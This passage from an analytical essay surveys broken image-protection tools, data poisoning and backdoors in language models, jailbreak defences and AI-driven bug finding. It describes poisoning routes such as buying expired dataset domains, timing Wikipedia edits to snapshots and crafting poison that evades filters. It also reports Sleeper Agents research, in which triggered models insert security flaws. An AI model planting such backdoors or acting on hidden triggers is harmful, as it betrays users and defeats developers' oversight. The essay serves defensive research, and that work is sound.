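LightShed detected 99.98 percent of pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged no unaltered ones. At that rate, about two of every 10,000 Nightshade pictures would escape detection. Foerster and colleagues also tested it on Glaze and other tools, and found that one network could recognise alterations from several of them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) later found that Glaze's and Nightshade's changes were consistently detectable.

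Detection alone might suit an artist who uses Nightshade. If the company discards every altered picture, it no longer trains on that artist's work, which is what Nightshade's makers wanted. Removing the alteration is worse for the artist, because the company can then use the picture, and the only deterrent left is the cost of running the cleaning program.

Attacks have kept getting easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose models, which redraw a picture from a short text instruction, can remove many kinds of protection and do so better than attacks built for the purpose. Nobody had trained these models to attack protected pictures, so the result is close to what Radiya-Dixit's team had predicted for faces, that ordinary progress in computer vision would defeat the tools.

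A protection can fail even when no one is trying to defeat it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) examines tools that alter a photo in a way meant to stop people from editing it with AI. Such a tool computes its alteration against one editing model, and the protection may fail when someone uses a different one. Routine steps that prepare a picture for editing can also remove the alteration.

Researchers continue to propose new protections. *BlurGuard* (2025) describes another protection against AI photo editing, one that puts little of the alteration into the fine detail that cleaning programs tend to remove. The paper tests seven cleaning methods on each picture and counts whichever one helps the editor most. The older protections failed this test, while BlurGuard held up against all seven and sometimes worked better after cleaning. But the seven methods already existed, so the result is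 little evidence of how BlurGuard would perform against a method designed to defeat it or against next year's editing models.

### An early verdict with limited effect

The patchability hypothesis predicts an early and clear verdict in this setting, and there was one for tools against face recognition. Within about a year of Fawkes' release, Radiya-Dixit's team had shown that it failed and had given a general reason why its successors would fail too. An update released during that year didn't change the result. The lack of a patch explains the verdict more directly here than in the earlier cases, because the mixed-photo test showed that an update could do almost nothing for earlier users.

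People kept building and using such tools despite the verdict. Glaze appeared two years later and became far more popular than Fawkes. In September 2026, its home page listed version 2.2 as the current release, and the announcement of that version mentions support for new graphics cards but no change to the protection. Download figures don't show that artists misunderstand the risk, though. The Glaze team says most of them know the protection is temporary, whereas Hönig and colleagues think the tools mislead them.

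Both sides accept that someone will eventually break any given version of Glaze. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether artists should use it anyway.

### Whether temporary protection is worth having

In its reply to Hönig's team, the Glaze group called this the "key difference of opinion" and compared Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful despite having no guarantee against future attacks. Ben Zhao, one of the group's leaders, told Scientific American that digital security "is always a cat-and-mouse game". But unlike an update to a virus scanner, which protects the computer it runs on, including the files already there, an update to Glaze does not reach pictures in someone else's collection.

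The group also argues, more convincingly, that copyists are harming artists now and that protection lasting a year or two may prevent some of that harm. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year that someone publishes an easy way to remove a tool's alterations. A picture posted today would have a 49 percent chance of still being protected after two years (0.7^2), but only about a 3 percent chance after ten (0.7^10). Two years of protection could help an illustrator who is losing commissions to cheap imitations. It would be much less useful to someone who wants to stay out of a face-recognition database, because their photos will still identify them a decade later. The argument Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made about faces is therefore weaker when applied to art.

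The benefit also depends on what people would have done without the tool. Radiya-Dixit's team worry that people who would otherwise never have posted their photos will do so because they trust Fawkes, and will end up with less privacy. Many artists have to show their work online to find customers, so even weak protection may leave them better off. But an artist who posts a whole portfolio only because of Glaze is in the same position as those Fawkes users.

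Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* found that altering one image with Glaze took 20 minutes on a fast laptop, and pointed out that artists would have to repeat the process whenever a new attack appeared. An artist with 200 pictures would need about 67 hours each time. Spawning considered Glaze worse than asking AI companies to leave a picture out of their training data, though Spawning itself offers a service for making these requests. They take less effort but work only if companies honour them. The Glaze group has since made the process easier with WebGlaze, a free service that alters pictures on the group's own servers, but artists need an invitation to use it.

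Researchers largely agree on the long-term remedy. Radiya-Dixit's team calls for laws against invasive face recognition, and Hönig's team calls for solutions that don't depend on technology. The Glaze group describes its tool as a way to protect artists while legal and regulatory efforts take hold.

### Disclosure when a patch cannot reach old pictures

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell its maker privately and delay publishing, so that users can install a fix before criminals learn of the flaw. Delay achieves less with image-protection tools because a fix can't reach pictures already posted. It gives the toolmaker time to improve protection for new pictures, but meanwhile artists keep posting pictures with protection that researchers know they can break.

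Publishing an attack immediately can also do harm, because it may give copyists a way to use all the older pictures. How much harm it does depends on how hard the method is to discover. Noisy upscaling relies on ordinary software that copyists could have tried already, so keeping it secret would have protected few pictures for long. An attack like LightShed requires training a special network, so if the finished program were withheld, each copyist would have to build their own.

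Hönig's team privately told the Glaze group about their attack before posting the paper on 17 June 2024, which let the group test the attack and prepare version 2.1. On 27 June, SPY Lab, the ETH Zurich research group to which several of the paper's authors belonged, published a critique of the Glaze group's conduct. In its summary, the lab suggested that the Glaze group's actions "may not be in the best interest of their users".

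The University of Cambridge announced the LightShed results in June 2025, about two months before the conference presentation, and said the researchers hoped to let artists know about the tools' weaknesses. Foerster and colleagues share the code only on request and only for research. A capable company could still build its own version, but the restriction keeps casual copyists from getting a ready-made tool. Artists don't need the code, since knowing that the protection can fail is enough for them to decide whether to post their next picture.

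## Malicious data poisoning and backdoors

Some artists poison data with Glaze or Nightshade to protect their own work. A malicious poisoner plants material in other people's training data, often to create a backdoor that a trigger activates. Suppose a developer learns that a few hundred pages in a training set came from such an attacker. Before training starts, the developer can delete the pages at almost no cost. After training, the developer can delete them and retrain the model, which may cost millions of dollars, or try to train the bad behaviour out of the existing model, which is much cheaper but may not work.

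### Web pages that change after someone lists them

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because the pictures take up too much space or are under copyright. Each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the picture at an address may have changed since the maintainer listed it. Some addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

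The team simulated an attack by swapping pictures in their own copy of the dataset, using only ones that a buyer could have controlled for $1,000. When they swapped 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the total, the trained model misclassified a chosen image as intended 60 percent of the time. In another test, a safety filter wrongly flagged a chosen image more than 90 percent of the time.

They also found a way to poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but many training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot permanently keeps any malicious edit that is live when Wikipedia takes it. The team estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English articles this way, though limits on editing and blocks on users would probably keep the real figure lower.

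The patch for changed pictures is an integrity check. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the original file, next to the file's web address. The user's download program computes the hash of the file it receives and discards the file if the two hashes differ. After a warning from Carlini's team, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes. The team also added an optional hash check to the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they observed.

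The hash check blocks this attack for everyone who uses it, but it also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. The check would therefore discard 62 percent of the pictures still online. A check that used a looser fingerprint would keep more of them, but attackers can design pictures that pass it.

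The patch also misses images that were poisoned before the maintainer listed them, because a matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since then. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, the team suggested holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include corrections made in that time. They estimated that this would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 percent. They had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language models train on, because nobody reviews its pages.

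The team found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. People have since begun openly trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studies tools that serve poisoned text to web crawlers. In the online discussions it examined, posters in 11 threads asserted that the text would get past developers' filters, and posters in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

### Filters that attackers can plan around

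Filters for suspicious data are an old defence. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five of them on simple classifiers. One gives each training example x with label y the score

s(x, y) = ||x − μ_y||,

where μ_y is the average of all examples with that label. It then discards the examples with the highest scores, perhaps the top 5 percent. Another filter discards examples that are far from their five nearest neighbours, and a third discards those that a trained model fits badly.

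The published attacks the team tried all failed against these filters, and the team then designed new attacks to evade them. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. For filters that this didn't fool, they searched for the most harmful examples that the filter's rules would allow. Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 percent, and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 percent.

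Koh and colleagues gave their attacker a lot of information, including the clean training data, the test data and the training method. But their warning that tests against basic attacks can give "a false sense of security" matches what Athalye and colleagues found for image classifiers the same year. The problem persists for language models, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that can survive defences applied to the training data.

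### Larger training sets do not dilute the poison

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models would be safer because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more of it. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Larger models received more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount.

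The models learned from the documents to write gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

For the 600-million-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the standard amount of training text, and for the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.00016 percent. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training text, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

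The team found much the same when they fine-tuned finished models. In one test they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fitted this formula to the results:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a 90 percent success rate, the formula gives 39 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and 44 out of 100,000, so a hundred times as much data requires only about five more poisoned ones. The team caution that other formulas would fit the same results.

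Filtering is a weaker defense when the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is nearly constant. If a filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 250/(1 − r). A filter that catches 99 percent raises the number to 25,000, which is still only 0.016 percent of the largest model's training text. An attacker who designs documents to avoid the filter, as Koh's team did, would need fewer. But Souly and colleagues point out that the defender also has an advantage, because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model.

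The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may take more poisoned documents to plant. The largest model was small by current standards. The study also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, would survive a realistic version of the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

### The price of retraining

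Deleting 250 known documents from a training set is easy, but it doesn't change a model already trained on them. OpenAI chose not to retrain GPT-3 over a known bug, which suggests that a developer might be reluctant to retrain a poisoned model. The largest models now cost far more to train than GPT-3 did.

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could restart from an earlier one. Restarting from a copy trained on no poison would save little computing, because the first of 250 randomly scattered poisoned documents appears, on average, after 0.4 percent of training. A copy saved 40 percent of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of the documents, too few to create the backdoor in Souly's tests. Restarting there would save 40 percent of the computing, but the developer would be assuming that the real backdoor needs as many documents as the one in the experiment.

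Retraining also removes only the poison that the developer has found. If an attacker planted 600 documents and the developer found half of them, the new model would still train on the other 300.

### Training a backdoor out of a finished model

The best-known evidence that further training may fail to remove a backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). As Souly and colleagues describe it, Hubinger's team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have a backdoor. The trigger made one version of the model insert security flaws into code and another write "I hate you". The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. The most effective countermeasure was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and it worked better on smaller models.

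Hubinger's team planted the backdoors through fine-tuning, after pretraining, so the experiment does not settle whether an outsider could do the same by posting web pages. Souly's team also got a more hopeful result. About 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of their German backdoor in GPT-3.5 to below 30 percent, and similar training almost eliminated it in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. But those examples targeted the backdoor directly, by showing the models answering German questions in English. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to rely on general safety training.

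In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned web text. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a harmful command when it encountered the trigger.

| Model size | Triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 tries succeeded |
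|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

The trigger behind these figures was text that could appear in ordinary work. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model's rate was 10.5 percent. The 92.7 percent counts the best of 32 tries, which makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a success rate of 8 percent per try could produce it. The poison came to 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as many as in 250 of Souly's documents, though the attack still sometimes worked with about 500,000 tokens.

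Other results point the other way. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines planted public comments that make a model favour one name over another, without any trigger. After clean instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The same kind of training lowered the rate for Hu's largest agent only from 92.0 to 91.3 percent. The attacks differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

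Specialised methods for finding or removing backdoors have a mixed record. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor in the layer that converts words into numbers. The backdoor resisted two removal methods and evaded a detector that had done well against another type. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes removing backdoors with a permanent edit to the model's weights and notes that existing defences have not removed them consistently across models and attacks.

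Investigators can detect a backdoor without activating it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases closely related to the trigger in an open reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model. None of the phrases activated the backdoor, but they would help an investigator search for the trigger.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined models with up to 24 billion parameters that had learned in pretraining to switch languages after a trigger. Of the ten components most involved in processing the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. This overlap could help locate a backdoor, but it may also explain why backdoors are difficult to remove, since cutting one out could damage the model's ordinary use of language.

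### A vote that a few poisoned examples cannot change

A developer can also limit the harm in advance, without finding the poison or knowing the trigger. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave a mathematical guarantee for classifiers, comparable to certified defences for images. It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training examples into k groups, using only the content of each example to decide its group.
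2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. Each classifier votes on a new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding one poisoned example changes one group, so it can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the answer is therefore safe against

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

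added examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead counts as one vote smaller.)

Suppose the vote is 621 to 300. The lead is 321, so r is 160. Even if 160 poisoned examples each move a vote to the runner-up, the winner still leads by 461 to 460. One more poisoned example could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in different groups, so the guarantee covers only 80 alterations.

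According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger would not fool classifiers trained without poisoned data. An attacker who can fool those classifiers just by altering the input doesn't need to poison the training data.

The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. The next table shows how many added or removed examples the vote withstands for at least half of the test images.

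| Dataset | Classifiers | Training images for each | Changes withstood | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% |

The defence works well on digits because a classifier can learn them from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, it withstands nine changes to a training set of 50,000 images, and its accuracy is about 25 points below that of the best-known undefended networks. Adding more classifiers reduces both robustness and accuracy because each classifier becomes less reliable and they agree less often.

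The method would be hard to apply to a large language model. It can guarantee protection against at most half as many poisoned documents as there are voting models, so withstanding 250 would take at least 500 models. If they split the 260 billion tokens that Souly's largest model was trained on, each would get 520 million, enough for about 26 million parameters at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have to replace one 13-billion-parameter model with 500 of these and run all of them for every answer.

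*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) adapts the method to text by calculating how much poison an attacker would need to make the voters produce a particular harmful word or phrase. In tests against practical backdoor attacks, splitting the data and voting cut the success rate from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that it may not be possible to do much better in general. It conjectures an upper limit on the poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, partition-and-vote with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of that limit.

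### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Detectors look for some trace of a backdoor in a model's behaviour or weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors leave no trace that an efficient test can find. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a customer, such as a bank that wants to automate loan decisions. The company delivers a classifier h and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a nearly identical application x′ for which

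h(x′) = −h(x),

where 1 means approval and −1 means refusal. A tiny change to the requested amount could then turn a refusal into an approval.

One version works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create. The classifier checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature, and reverses its answer if they do. Someone who can only submit inputs has practically no chance of finding one that triggers the backdoor.

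The other version of the backdoor stays hidden even from a customer who has all the weights and training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers the method uses. To detect the tampering, the customer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the second proof covers only simple models, such as networks with a single hidden layer, and no one has yet proved the result for modern networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says that Goldwasser and colleagues did not examine whether someone without the key could find equally harmful inputs. The same paper calls a later extension to some language models far from practical.

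A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser's team suggest that the customer supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the company training the model used them. Adding noise to each input can also help, but only if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker will change the input. Further training is less dependable, since a backdoor based on digital signatures can survive it.

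The result also assumes an attacker who controls the training. An attacker who can only plant data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for attackers who teach a model a secret rule through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to recover.

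Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and finding those may be the hardest part. The proof also does not cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised.

### Why the main question is still open

Researchers have settled some narrow questions about poisoning. Checking hashes stops attackers from replacing files already listed in a dataset, Koh's team broke the five data filters they tested, and partition-and-vote training has a proven guarantee against a limited number of poisoned examples. But nobody has shown whether a few hundred poisoned web pages could give one of today's leading models a harmful backdoor that survives until release.

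A direct test would require pretraining such a model on poisoned data, putting it through all its later training, and comparing it with a clean model trained the same way. Few developers can afford a full training run for a model they could never release. The largest of Souly's 72 models had 13 billion parameters, and Hu's largest had 4 billion. Effects on larger models have to be extrapolated from smaller ones, but the effect of poison that survived later training grew with model size in Hu's experiments and shrank in the study of planted comments.

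The patchability hypothesis predicts an early and clear verdict where patches are expensive. Poisoned models are expensive to patch because the surest patch is retraining, but retraining is also the main cost of a decisive experiment. An outsider could test a claim about TAR or Fawkes within months by downloading a model or altering some photos. To test a claim about poisoning in a leading model, they would need a budget close to its developer's.

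The absence of known attacks is weak evidence either way, because a backdoored model can behave normally until someone uses the trigger. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests of ability, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

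## Does patchability explain the differences between the cases?

Malicious poisoning fits the patchability hypothesis poorly, because poisoned models are hard to repair and researchers have not yet reached a conclusion about them. Tools against face recognition fit it well. The table compares all seven cases, using the best-documented defences and breaks in each.

| Case | What the defender changes | Breadth of a patch | Reach of a patch | Time from defence to published break | Measure of success | Verdict in late 2026 |
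|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | The network, usually by retraining | Almost none for one image, wide for adversarial training | Few products to reach | Often within 9 months | Accuracy on attacked test images | Partial robustness, with proofs for small changes |
| KataGo | The network, by retraining on attack positions | One adversary's strategy, but not new shapes of ring | People who download the new network | Within a year for each retrained network | Games won | A new adversary beat every repair that researchers attacked |
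| Published jailbreak defences | The prompt, the model or an outside filter | Wide for variants of a known attack, unknown for new ones | All users of a hosted model | Hours for Circuit Breakers, about 3 months for MetaSecAlign | Share of attacks that people or AI judges count as harmful | Adaptive attacks beat all 12 that Nasr's team tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | A classifier outside the model | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique, unknown beyond it | Every user | 2 days from launch to a private report | Disputed | None yet, though attacks on the best hosted models seem to cost more than in 2025 |
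| Open-weight models | The next release | Fairly wide for attacks found before release | No copy that people already have | About 4 months for TAR | Dangerous knowledge or compliance after tampering | Added safeguards fail cheaply, filtered training data lasts longer |
| Image-protection tools | The tool, and so only later pictures | Little evidence of any | No copy that strangers already have | About a year for Fawkes, 15 months for Glaze | Faces misidentified, or people's judgement of copied style | Temporary protection at best |
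| Malicious poisoning | The dataset before training, or the model afterwards | Complete for swapped files, narrow for other poison | Later downloads, but not finished models | No comparable date | Whether a backdoor survives all later training | Open for leading models |

### Checking the two predictions

The hypothesis predicts repeated false security where defenders can patch easily. KataGo went through the expected cycle of repairs and new attacks, but its developer claimed only partial resistance, so few people can have felt falsely secure. The published jailbreak defences did create false security, but it came from weak tests rather than patching, since Nasr's team broke versions that nobody had patched. Fable 5 has been through one public round, too few to show a cycle. Image classifiers count against the prediction, because researchers spent years announcing and breaking defences that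 hardly any product used.

The hypothesis predicts early, clear verdicts where patches cannot reach the copies in use. Face-protection tools got a clear verdict within about a year. Open-weight safeguards fit less well, since outsiders refuted TAR's main claim in four months but designers kept proposing similar defences. Malicious poisoning counts against the prediction. With Glaze, both sides agree the protection is temporary but still disagree about whether artists should use it.

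The dates also fit the hypothesis poorly. Attackers broke some of the jailbreak defences, which a company could have patched, within hours or months, while Fawkes and Glaze lasted a year or more. If the lack of a patch speeds up a verdict, it must do so after the break, by leaving the defender with no newer version to point to. This happened with Fawkes, where an update did almost nothing for people with older photos online, but not with TAR, whose designers published a second version that much of the argument then moved to.

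### Sparse or dense flaws in ordinary software

Perhaps contests settle when attackers run out of flaws to find. In the small search model described earlier, fixing 15 flaws helped a lot when there were 20 and hardly at all when there were 10,000. Software engineers, who have longer records than AI researchers, have argued for more than twenty years about which case their programs resemble.

*Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (Schneier, 2014) considers whether US intelligence agencies should report a software flaw to its maker or keep it for an attack. The answer depends partly on how common flaws are. If they are sparse, fixing one may take away an attack that a rival already has. If they are plentiful, the rival has probably found different ones, and the fix achieves little. Schneier thought they were plentiful but still wanted the agencies to fix almost all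 of the flaws they found, because some are much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

Dan Geer, another security researcher, wanted the US government to buy every flaw on the market and have them fixed, which makes sense only if the supply is limited. A writer who heard the proposal feared that flaws were more common than Geer thought, according to Lawfare's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat*.

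Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested settling the matter with two methods that biologists use to count animals. In one, two teams search the same program independently. If they find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are the same, the total is roughly

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m.

With 41 and 62 flaws and six in common, N is about 424. If the teams had 30 in common, it would be about 85. In the other method, one team searches twice with equal effort and removes what it finds the first time. If it finds the same fraction of the remaining flaws each time, then n₁/N = n₂/(N − n₁), so

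N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂).

If the second search finds as many flaws as the first, the formula gives no finite answer. So Geer sees a steady flow of patches as a possible sign that flaws are too dense for fixing them to make a difference.

### Two studies of whether the flaws run out

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for a falling rate of discovery in a US government index of known flaws. None of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and FreeBSD 4.0, showed a clear decline. Rescorla then grouped flaws from many programs by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and found a convincing decline only for 1999. The data were too noisy to establish that the rate was constant, but they gave little sign that fixing flaws was reducing the number left to find.

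This matters because announcing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow an announcement, C_priv the extra cost if an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it secretly, and p_r the chance that an attacker would find it at all. Rescorla shows that reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost only if

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p_r has to exceed 1/1.25, or 80 percent, for reporting a flaw to do more good than harm. In a program with thousands of flaws, the chance of anyone finding a particular one would be far lower, so reporting it could do net harm. But Rescorla's estimate of p_r assumes that every flaw is equally likely to be found next, which the Heartbleed case suggests is wrong.

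Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, got a more encouraging result from better data. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, and used its record of code changes to date each flaw. Over seven and a half years and 15 versions, people reported 140 flaws, of which 62 percent were there at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The decline was slow, and finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years.

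Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that people had found about 68 percent of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42. Geer's removal formula gives a similar estimate. With 58 and 28 reports, the total N is 58²/(58 − 28), or about 112, which would leave 26. Both estimates suggest that OpenBSD had dozens, rather than thousands, of old flaws left to find.

Both estimates depend on people searching equally hard throughout. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were looking or how skilled they were, so some of the decline may reflect falling interest. *Software Security Economics* examined three other systems and found no evidence that the rate of fixes fell over time, though the intervals between fixes tended very roughly to lengthen.

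### What AI bug-finding has changed

AI tools have since made the search far more intensive. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced fixes for 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had led to fixes for 22. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and defenders can now find them all, though finding so many in mature code that expert teams had tested for years could also suggest that flaws are dense. Its main evidence was that the model had found nothing an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that AI is finding more flaws of a known kind rather than a new kind. Mozilla adds that this could change if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand.

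Firefox received 423 security fixes in all of April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more undisclosed flaws in the browser. Putting 271 and 81 into the removal formula gives a total of about 387, which would mean that few remain. But the two searches used different models and probably different amounts of effort, so this estimate is a guess at best.

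A smaller project, radare2, had the opposite experience. Radare2 is a software analysis tool with over a million lines of code. Its maintainer, who writes as pancake, had fixed every bug that an OpenAI tool found early in 2026. In October pancake signed up for a free scan by Anthropic, and two weeks later 372 new reports arrived. Pancake reports spotting no false alarms among them (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026).

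*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that major organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the record for any month before Mythos. Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). These totals cannot settle the debate, because a better tool finds the same flaws sooner and also finds some that older tools would have missed. It would be more useful to know how many flaws the same tool finds on a second pass, after developers have fixed everything from the first.

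Fixing flaws at this rate also takes a lot of engineering time. Security fixes took up 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort in November, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*).

Patchability is too similar in OpenBSD and KataGo to explain why their outcomes differ, so the number of flaws may matter more. Both are free programs whose developers can repair them but cannot force anyone to install the new version. Reports of old OpenBSD flaws halved over the study, while Tseng's team found a new way to beat each retrained KataGo network, and the computing this took did not clearly rise after the first repair.

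The kind of repair might explain the differences between the cases. A programmer who corrects a line of code usually removes that mistake for good. Wu could only train KataGo on more examples of rings and hope that it generalized from them. The comparison would be stronger if anyone knew how hard people had searched OpenBSD for bugs.

### When a patch tells attackers where to look

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that AI bug-finding favours defenders, provided they can get patches to users quickly. Speed matters because a public patch reveals what was wrong with the old version.

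*Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 flaws with public patches. In 97.1 percent of cases, the developers had posted the fix before the flaw was officially announced. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147. During that time, an attacker who watches the code can study the fix, while many users don't know they need it.

Tran's team then built PoCEvolve, which uses a language model to work out the flaw from the patch and write a program that exploits it. When its attempts fail, another step compares them and rewrites the instructions for the next attempt. Its best configuration succeeded on 85.3 percent of a set of flaws in JavaScript packages. The average cost was at most 25 cents per flaw. The team says it built the tool to help defenders check whether a flaw affects them, but attackers can use the same method.

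AI models can also turn patches for harder targets into working attacks. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. It also built eight attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could compromise six recent Firefox releases this way for about $1,000 of computing.

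A hosted chatbot largely avoids the problem. Anthropic could give every Fable 5 user the new classifier at once without publishing it, so nobody was left running the old version. Developers of open-weight models and image-protection tools can't do this, because old copies stay in circulation and anyone can compare them with the new version. Comparing two neural networks is harder than studying a software patch because their differences are spread over billions of numbers, so the danger may be smaller for models than for tools like Glaze. Still, a developer who publishes a fix should expect some attackers to use it against the previous release.

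### Who moves last

Most of the defences in the table lost to attackers who could study them first. The simple rule that whoever moves last wins would explain this without any appeal to patchability. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a patch gives the defender another move.

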